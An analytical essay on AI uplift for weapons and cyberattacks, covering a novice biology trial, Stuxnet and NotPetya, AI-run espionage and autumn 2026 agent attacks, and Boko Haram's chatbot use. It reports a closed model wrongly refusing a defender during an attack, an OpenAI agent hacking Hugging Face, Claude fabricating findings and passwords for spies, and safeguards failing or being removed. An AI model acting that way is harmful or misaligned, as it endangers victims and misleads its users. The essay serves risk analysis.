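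### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public experiment on that question. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

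All participants had safety training and a four-hour course in using AI, then worked on their own. The researchers set five tasks that together simulated, using low-risk materials, the kind of work involved in producing a virus. They told participants what to achieve but not how to do it or what to use. The staff who graded the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers registered the trial's design before it started.

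The main measure was how many people completed all three of the core tasks. Hardly anyone did, in either group:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption for the core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Outside forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

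Both the researchers and the forecasters, who included subject experts, had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Instead the AI group did very slightly worse, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

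The cell-growing result is the most favourable to the view that AI helps, but it isn't very secure. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants. It passed among regular attenders, on a test that looked only for improvement, which is easier to pass. The researchers also compared several outcomes, so one of them might look good by chance. The pattern across the 22 steps is harder to explain by chance, although the steps aren't independent, since anyone who gets far in a task has passed all the early ones.

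How participants used the models helps explain the modest results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn much of the skill by watching somebody else do it. In one task the models often gave wrong technical answers. Participants with AI asked for their materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the models' errors, but a novice has little to check them against. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

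### How far the trial settles the matter

The trial doesn't prove that AI gives no help. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The range for the main result runs from AI cutting success by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The results are enough to reject the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people with AI failed. Smaller effects remain possible, and a small effect across many people could still matter.

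In several ways the trial was easier than what Aum faced. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and nobody was hunting them. They did each task separately and never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that such people could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project.

In other ways the trial probably understates what AI can do now. The models it used are well over a year old. Participants varied widely in how much they used them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though heavier users did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues say their figures shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate.

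The participants also had less training than Aum's scientists, such as Endo. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, and they point to recent projects in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. If so, the greatest concern is a few half-qualified specialists rather than the general public, and a trial of undergraduates can't measure how much such specialists gain. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open debate.

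Other studies don't settle the question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, gave written and computing tasks to 57 novices, ten of them without a scientific background. It included no laboratory work, so it tested knowledge and reasoning but not the skill Danzig had in mind. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on practical uplift mixed. Earlier studies, often with few participants and older models, found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless stand-in tasks. Researchers have to use stand-ins because testing the real tasks could break the law or an arms-control treaty, and nobody knows exactly how well success at the stand-ins predicts success at the real tasks.

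AI developers have had to decide on precautions with this evidence. In 2025 three of them reached a new level of concern about biological and chemical misuse, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability", its label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, a first for its models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's own scheme.

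OpenAI and Anthropic both described their decisions as precautions. They had not shown that the models could help a novice make a weapon, but they could not rule it out. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models available in the trial, where it and its competitors made no clear difference to the main result. That doesn't make Anthropic's caution a mistake, because the trial reported months after the release and its range of uncertainty includes effects that a developer would want to guard against.

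### Why a medicine is harder to make than a poison

Carelessness does save real work in the design of a molecule. A medicine has to act on its target in the body, and at a dose that works it has to leave the rest of the patient more or less unharmed. Pharmacologists measure the gap with a ratio called the therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = dose that harms half of those who take it ÷ dose that works for half of them

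If a drug works at 10 milligrams and does harm at 1,000, its therapeutic index is 100 and a doctor has a wide margin for error. If it does harm at 20, the index is 2, and ordinary differences between patients can make the usual dose dangerous. Drug developers abandon many compounds that work against the disease because they do too much harm to the rest of the body, and showing that a compound is safe enough takes years of trials. A poisoner needs no gap between the two doses, so he has no use for those trials.

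This is the same problem as telling military vehicles from civilian ones, except that the targets are inside a human body. It also means that a design program can be good enough for a careless user before it is good enough for a careful one. Bengio and colleagues mention an early demonstration in which researchers took software meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. Predicting that a molecule will cure somebody without hurting them is much harder.

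It is less clear how much a poisoner gains from this. Designs from AI tools often fail when made and tested, and the maker has to survive handling the substance. The careful user has an enormous amount of extra work to do here, but the careless user was never held back by a lack of toxic enough molecules, since many poisons are already known. Aum's nerve gas had been invented decades earlier, and a new one would have solved none of the sect's actual problems.

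The asymmetry is a bigger problem for people who decide who gets such tools. The software that helps a chemist avoid toxicity has to contain information about toxicity. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best tools. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

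Closing off scientific data would hurt many researchers in order to hinder very few attackers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a compromise with tiers of access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the data most open to misuse. Someone would then have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a graduate student at a little-known university may find that harder to prove than a drug company would.

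### Weapons that can reach their own users

A contagious disease is the clearest example of a weapon that is hard to contain because, unlike a bomb, it keeps spreading after the attack. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection, and the attacker has chosen none of them. The attacker also cannot stop the spread, even if it reaches their own side.

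For most groups that is a strong reason to leave such weapons alone, because even attackers who don't mind killing strangers usually have some people they want to spare. A movement that wants to govern a territory needs living people in it, and one that depends on donations and recruits would lose both if it made its own supporters ill. States have the same reason to avoid these weapons, and more to lose.

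The deterrent fails with people who want everyone to die or who believe they will be spared. Aum came to believe something like the latter, since Asahara taught for a time that only his followers would survive the apocalypse. But the two biological agents it seriously tried to use don't normally spread from person to person, so its record doesn't show that it was ready to release something it could never control. The deterrent may also fail with people who misjudge how far a disease will spread, a mistake that a group as badly informed about its own work as Aum could easily make.

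Very few groups hold such beliefs, and fewer still have the means to act on them. That is some comfort, but less than it would be with other weapons, because a contagious agent could do enormous damage even if only one group ever succeeded. The rarity of such groups also makes it hard to judge from experience how much any AI safeguard helps. Years without an attack could mean that the safeguards work or that nobody capable is trying.

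### Who has the advantage in biosecurity

Bengio and colleagues are cautious about the overall balance between offence and defence. They cite one study, by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, which suggests that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the study's reasoning.

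It finds four advantages for the attacker. Diseases spread faster than people can develop, test and distribute vaccines. Making a dangerous agent costs far less than maintaining vaccines, stockpiles and emergency services against it. An attacker needs only one of the more than 1,500 pathogens that infect humans, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can fail repeatedly, but a single failure by the defenders could be a catastrophe. The defenders' one advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, which the RAND researchers think may shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

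Defenders are slow partly because a medicine, unlike a poison, has to be safe. A vaccine goes into healthy people, perhaps billions of them, so even a rare side effect matters. Regulators rightly want evidence before they allow it, while an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval.

Aum's history weakens some of this argument. The sect could fail many times and keep trying, but it spent millions of dollars and ended up without a biological weapon. Counting only the cost of a successful attack leaves out the money other groups would waste on failed ones. The defenders' better access to skill and equipment also looks more important in this case than its place in a list of five suggests, because lacking both was a large part of why the sect failed.

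Defenders also don't need a separate defense for each pathogen. Cleaning the air in buildings works against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Turner lists measures like this, as do Bengio and colleagues. With these measures, defenders avoid the identification problem, much as the careless attacker does, because a filter can remove a virus without anyone knowing which virus it is, as long as the filter is harmless to the people in the room. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, which stops some attackers before there is any disease to treat. Screening does require telling dangerous orders from harmless ones, and it can raise false alarms.

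AI can help attackers or defenders. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect it to improve detection and crisis response but also to make more sophisticated weapons possible. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes that biology favours attack but finds it "conceivable" that technology could shift the balance towards defence.

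Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives a theoretical reason for some hope. In its simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Attackers find many gaps at first, but a well-funded defender eventually closes most of them. If biology worked the same way, the dangerous period would come after AI had made attackers more capable but before governments had spent much on defence.

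They didn't model biology, though, and it may not behave like software. A company can fix a hole in a program overnight by sending out an update, but nobody can update the human immune system that way, and new vaccines still need trials. The comparison fits better with air filtration, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment, which governments can build up before they know what they will face. Those measures would also help against natural epidemics, so the case for paying for them doesn't depend on how many groups like Aum there are or how much a chatbot would have helped Endo.

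## Stuxnet, NotPetya and AI in computer attacks

Some malicious programs copy themselves between computers, so their makers face much the same containment problem as someone releasing a contagious disease. Stuxnet and NotPetya both spread far beyond their targets. Security researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, and the only equipment it is documented to have damaged was at the Iranian site it was meant for. But NotPetya disabled companies across the world in 2017. Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, later confirmed to Wired an estimate of $10 billion in damage.

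### Two programs made by states

Stuxnet's makers wanted to slow Iran's uranium enrichment by damaging the centrifuges at Natanz. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, call Stuxnet an American and Israeli attack, as most analysts do, though neither government has officially admitted it. They note that it used four zero days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't yet know about. A zero day becomes much less useful once developers learn of it, so four was a lot to use in one operation.

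NotPetya apparently took much less preparation. Its makers reused existing tools, and its first victims were more or less anyone who did their taxes with a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the files back, so its purpose was evidently disruption. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and several other attacks.

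| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Slow uranium enrichment at one site | Disrupt Ukraine |
| Effort | Five to ten core developers for about six months, plus testers and managers | No good public estimate |
| Knowledge of the target | The exact equipment and how it was set up | Little beyond which software Ukrainian companies used |
| Spread | About 100,000 computers by September 2010, some 60% of them in Iran | Ukraine, then companies in dozens of countries |
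| Unintended damage | Cleaning up infected computers | About $1.5 billion at Merck, FedEx and Maersk alone |

The figures for how many people developed Stuxnet and how far it spread are estimates by Symantec, a security company that published one of the main analyses. The figures for the companies' losses come from Andy Greenberg's 2018 account of NotPetya in Wired.

Much of Stuxnet's cost went into secrecy, so the difference in effort overstates how much work it took to tell targets apart. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, estimated in 2013 that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, so that Iran would see centrifuges failing and not know why. Stuxnet's makers also needed most of their knowledge of Natanz just to damage the centrifuges, whether or not they cared about bystanders. Sparing everyone else may have added fairly little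 to the cost.

NotPetya's makers may not have been merely careless. Craig Williams, a researcher at the network company Cisco, told Greenberg that the wider damage was deliberate and meant as a warning to companies that do business in Ukraine. If he is right, many of the foreign victims were intended targets, and NotPetya was less indiscriminate than it seems. But it also reached Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, which is easier to explain as carelessness.

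Stuxnet and NotPetya were both built by governments that could pay skilled staff for months and protect them from arrest. They are good evidence that a state can choose whether to spare bystanders, but they don't show what a small group could do. A small group might fail to build even an indiscriminate program like NotPetya, much as Aum failed with its biological weapons.

### Containing the spread and containing the damage

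Stuxnet's makers contained its damage far better than its spread. The expected harm to bystanders depends on both:

bystander damage = machines reached × share of them damaged × cost per damaged machine

Suppose a program reaches 100,000 machines that don't belong to its target, and each damaged machine costs $5,000 to replace. If the program damages all of them, the bill is $500 million. If it mistakenly damages only one in 1,000, the bill is $500,000. An attacker could also reduce the bill to $500,000 with a program that damages every one of these machines it reaches but reaches only 100.

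These precautions can fail for different reasons. Limiting the damage depends on the program recognising its target correctly, including on machines that nobody tested it on. To limit the spread, an attacker has to know how networks connect, which even their owners often don't. NotPetya reached multinational companies largely through their offices in Ukraine, because their internal networks linked those offices to the ones in other countries.

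Limiting a program's damage but not its spread also gives other people copies of it. Stuxnet's makers set it to stop spreading in June 2012, but by then security companies had been analyzing it for two years.

Recognising the right target can be easier for a program than for a drone. A drone may see a moving lorry for only a few seconds, while a program can spend a long time examining the computer it is on, which usually isn't disguised. With 100,000 infected computers and one intended site, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 wrong targets. Stuxnet caused no known physical damage at other sites, so its real rate must have been much lower. Its makers achieved this by knowing what to look for. Getting that knowledge was the hard part, just as the hard part for a commander is finding out where the civilians are.

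### Spies, extortionists and saboteurs

Spies usually need to tell targets apart because they need secrecy. A program that crashes thousands of computers soon attracts attention, and most of those computers wouldn't hold anything a spy wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Even this group sometimes gathered information widely and chose its targets afterwards. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used data it collected on guests to single out people connected with Ukraine.

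Extortionists need victims who can pay and who believe that paying will help. A criminal who locks a company's files has to be able to unlock them, or later victims will hear that paying doesn't work and refuse. NotPetya would have been a very poor way to make money because its victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. Extortionists who threaten to publish stolen data don't need to restore anything, but they do need victims with something worth keeping private.

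Criminals who need suitable victims don't have to choose them before breaking in. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, who searched the internet for any way into any organisation. Once inside, they typically looked for customer records. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Indiscriminate entry suited these criminals because they could decide later who was worth extorting.

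Saboteurs may not need to stay hidden or leave the victim able to recover. A state still has some reason to show restraint, because its own companies or allies may be connected to the victim and other governments may retaliate. A small group with no country to protect has less reason to hold back, though its members may use the same banks and hospitals as everyone else.

A computer can also be hacked without anyone having chosen it as a target. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent did not appear to be aiming at specific targets, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). As AI agents do more of the work, their users have to worry about reliability as well as their own intentions.

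### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 models, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later, whereas earlier theory mostly treated the offense–defense balance as fixed.

Their software model is about searching for flaws. The attacker benefits from any flaw it finds that the defender has missed:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

- S is the average number of flaws that the attacker can use.
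- N is the total number of flaws in the software.
- A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average.
- "min" means the smaller of two numbers, because nobody can find more flaws than exist.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side finds five. The defender has missed 15 out of 20, or three-quarters. The attacker's five are a random selection, so on average three-quarters of them are still open, which gives the attacker 3.75 usable flaws. The same calculation for other levels of effort gives:

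| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 3.75 |
| 18 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0 |

At first, each side finds a few flaws, mostly different ones, so more searching helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker. Military planners know a similar effect from long borders, where a defender leaves gaps until it has enough troops to cover the whole line.

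Garfinkel and Dafoe assume for simplicity that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that the number each side finds rises in proportion to its effort until none are left. They find that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't change the basic pattern. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. In the extreme case, both use the same tool, it finds the same ten flaws for each, and the attacker has none left to use. New flaws help the attacker, so defenders have to find old ones faster than programmers create new ones.

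The late advantage for defenders is also weaker than the table suggests if the attacker needs only one flaw. When each side has found 19 of the 20 flaws, the attacker has just 0.95 usable flaws on average, but it still has a 95% chance of knowing the one the defender missed. Defenders have to find almost all the flaws before such an attacker is likely to fail.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a repair and every user has to install it. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before an attack, the attacker has 7.5 usable flaws when each side finds ten, and ten when each side finds 20. The attacker's position then keeps improving as both sides find more flaws, and the balance never shifts towards defence.

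The model also includes only one defended system, but an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try thousands of systems and get in wherever repairs are slowest. A well-defended bank may be past the turning point while a small online shop is still far from it.

### A campaign against chosen organisations

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

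Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the practical work. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. People chose the organisations to attack and decided which stolen data to keep. Once inside, the AI searched large amounts of data, identified important accounts and ranked what it found by its value to a spy, work that a group without AI would need analysts to do.

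Reliability was a problem here too. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Such mistakes hurt a careful attacker more than a careless one. A spy who needs one ministry's files has to know whether they are real, but a thief trying thousands of websites can move on to the next.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in how people read the episode, since its report also argues that Claude is valuable for defence. But the division of labour the report describes seems to have lasted. In the operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people still set the targets and reviewed the thefts, while AI usually did much of the work in between. By then this way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated,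 including individuals working alone.

Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attackers are. A broader analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It similarly concludes that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that these users stand out more for how well they coordinate AI systems.

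AI could also make it easier to acquire the knowledge needed for an attack like Stuxnet. The Russian espionage group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and, within several days, worked out the product's design and its suppliers. Careful targeting requires a lot of this kind of research. But the group was stealing information, so a mistake would mostly have wasted its time. An attacker who wants to damage only one plant's machinery needs an accurate description of the target, and an AI assistant is poorly suited to providing one because it sometimes makes things up.

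### Attacks on whoever is exposed

Several attacks in the autumn of 2026 were much less selective about their targets. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one hacker's AI agents, starting on 25 September, tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies within a few weeks. The AI cost about $5,000. Most of the websites were online stores, according to *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026). Reuters, which broke the story, could not determine whether the hacker stole any data.

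Each attempt cost about $4 and about one in 12 succeeded, so an attacker who would take any of the stores paid only about $50 per breach. At the same rate, an attacker who needed one particular store would have failed 11 times out of 12. That attacker could spend more than $4 on the store, but the careless attacker doesn't have to. The careless attacker's advantage comes simply from having 1,200 acceptable targets instead of one.

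In November Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto writes that the operators were Russian-speaking and that data on their server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The AI system automatically turned newly published security patches into attacks on sites that hadn't installed them. It worked quickly but left obvious traces, which would be a serious defect for a spy but tolerable for a thief who leaves quickly.

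Ten days later the head of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said AI agents had carried out five attacks there, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three were against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers, and that two of those three succeeded. The attacks caused no major disruption. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so it isn't clear whether they tried to cause any.

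Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within hours. It warned that each of the agents' actions looks like normal traffic by itself. This makes the false-alarm problem Axelsson described in 2000 even harder, and defenders now have less time to deal with it.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

These attacks fit the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which better tools help attackers. So do Google's counts of zero days that attackers used. According to Otto, there were 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. But August is only one month, and Google can count only attacks that somebody noticed. A rise would also fit many other theories. The model's distinctive prediction is a later fall, and there is no sign of that yet.

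Officials seem to expect something similar. Northern Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NI Cyber Security Centre, writes in *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* that AI is making attacks faster and easier in the near term and has strong potential to improve defences in the future. This forecast doesn't show that the advantage will shift to defenders.

Defenders are finding more flaws. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, has published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But each flaw still needs a working fix, which users then have to install. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI quickly uncovers old flaws.

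AI can write fixes too, but people still have to test them, and a hospital can't restart its equipment every time an update arrives. Until users receive the update, publishing a fix can leave them worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because the fix itself can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

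On 21 October, developers repaired two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days, but Google found that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Useless attacks still take up defenders' time, because someone has to find out which ones are real.

Britain's agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many of the autumn's attacks exploited weaknesses that defenders have known about for decades, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. Finding more flaws wouldn't have protected those victims, so how quickly defenders fix flaws will probably matter more over the next few years than how many each side finds.

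AI has also helped defenders respond to attacks. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first asked for help from a closed model, one that people can use only through its developer's service. The model's safeguards made it refuse, a false positive that denied a defender help during an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to help fend off the attack.

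### The open-weight delay

Defenders may get a head start because the most capable models are closed at first. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber tests, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a delay of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

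The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the delay shrank and then grew again. AISI found a delay of about four months on short, specific tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a delay of about four months, judging that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't measure how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

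The delay also differs between skills. On a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a timed test it completed 130 attack tasks, against 247 for Mythos 5. If these scores are a fair guide, open-weight models have caught up first in the skill most useful to defenders. That is mildly encouraging, although attackers also need to find flaws.

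The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. In the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws, if each side has found ten, the attacker can use five. If a better closed model then helps the defenders find and repair 18 while the attacker is still at ten, the attacker's usable flaws fall to one. When the attacker gets an equally good open-weight model and also finds 18, that number rises only to 1.8. But if the defenders do nothing during those months of delay, the attacker who finds 18 has nine usable flaws.

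Attackers don't always have to wait. The hacker who tried 1,200 websites used Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the spies of 2025 used Claude. A company that runs a closed model can at least detect and ban such people, though Anthropic did so only after some break-ins had succeeded. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. An open-weight model may also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

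Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that governments may need to restrict open models because of the risk of widespread attacks. Others think such models help defenders more than attackers, and Hugging Face's experience is a good example. Developers can also offer their newest models to vetted defenders first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before its wider release. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress has undercut attempts to keep these abilities with well-meaning users. That is slightly overstated if the delay is still around six months, which is long enough for most organisations to install an update. They may not install it, though, given how many of the autumn's victims hadn't changed a default password.

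## Boko Haram's use of chatbots and the price of choosing victims

An armed group that wants to kill the villagers who inform on it has to find out who they are, and often only their neighbours know, whereas a thief who will rob any of 1,200 online stores needs to know very little about each one. Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, has killed both people it singled out and people who happened to live where it attacked. Since about 2023 it has used chatbots. Former members say these helped with weapons, tactics and keeping fighters alive, but there is little sign that they helped anyone choose victims.

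### What former members described

Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at the University of Cambridge, published the main study in July 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-eastern Nigeria, about two each, which gave her some chance to revisit earlier answers. People are usually reluctant to discuss the subject. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

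The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Her interviewees had left the movement by then, and most could speak only about 2023 and 2024. One knew about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. So most of the chatbots they described are at least two years old.

Both factions learned from outsiders. Former members of ISWAP, the faction loyal to the Islamic State, said that foreign operatives gave repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) quotes a former commander who recalled first seeing OpenAI's logo during a demonstration on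 a big screen. The trainers also supplied laptops and continued to help afterwards. Former members of the rival faction, JAS (the initials of its Arabic name), said they had trained through other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks this knowledge travels along the same routes as knowledge of weapons and drones, which fits the Islamic State's use of visiting trainers to teach ISWAP about drones.

Each faction then set up its own AI teams. These had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. They worked behind the front line, questioning the chatbots, turning the answers into advice for commanders, and teaching others. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions up the chain of command. This arrangement makes the skill less dependent on any one member. Hundreds of fighters could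 also get answers through a handful of accounts, so the number of suspicious users that an AI company detects may be a poor guide to how many people those users serve.

The teams used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked for help with identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving explosives, planning attacks, logistics, and keeping their activities secret. After an attack, they asked what had gone wrong. A harmless person might have made some of these requests. ISWAP fighters who had failed to get past the trench around an army base asked about jumping motorcycles, as a stunt rider might. Requests about explosives are much harder to mistake for innocent ones, and Juelich told AFP that safeguards should have stopped them but had not.

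Most of these tasks concern reliability and the user's own safety. One former fighter told Juelich that AI was appealing because "trial and error can kill you", according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Another recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. Any army has these problems, whether or not it cares about civilians.

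The uses were also conventional. Some former members were open to the idea of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, but they described AI improving the guns, bombs and raids the movement already relied on. Boko Haram's quick adoption of chatbots is therefore compatible with the conservatism of most armed groups, because a group can easily try a chatbot without giving up any weapon it trusts.

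### How far to trust the accounts

Earlier research had found that jihadists used AI mostly for propaganda. That research relied heavily on what groups leave behind online, where propaganda is easier to find than a fighter's question to a chatbot about a jammed weapon. Juelich could ask in interviews about work that never appears in public, which is a good reason to take her finding seriously even though it differs from the earlier research. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover.

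The accounts are also more credible because people from two hostile factions told similar stories. Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024) estimated that over the previous two years the factions may have done each other more damage than the states around Lake Chad had done to either. The factions had little reason to agree on a story while they were fighting. But former members may have talked since leaving, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

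Many of Juelich's interviewees were recalling events from a year or more before, which weakens their evidence. By comparison, *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, included interviews with two dozen defectors who had left between ten days and a month earlier. Juelich's interviewees probably remember well that their unit had a laptop and a teacher. They are less likely to remember exactly what a chatbot answered, or how much of a new idea came from the chatbot rather than from the man who typed the question.

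The interviewees were also a selected group who had left, agreed to talk, and in many cases held enough rank to see the AI teams at work. Twenty-seven such people can establish that something happened in both factions, but not how common it was. Their motives are also uncertain. A former commander might exaggerate AI's importance to seem worth listening to, or credit a chatbot with a bomb to play down his own role.

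The biggest gap in the evidence is how much difference AI made. Former members said that their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but nobody compared them with a similar group that had no chatbot. Boko Haram had been making bombs for years and had advisers from the Islamic State, so it was already capable without AI. A commander who has just lost 30% of his men may also realize without a chatbot's help that he sent too many.

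Summaries of the study differ on how strong its claims are. According to HSToday, Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", including drone attacks at several places at once. ISWAP did carry out such an attack in October 2025, but most of the interviewees had left by then, so their evidence supports only the more cautious claim.

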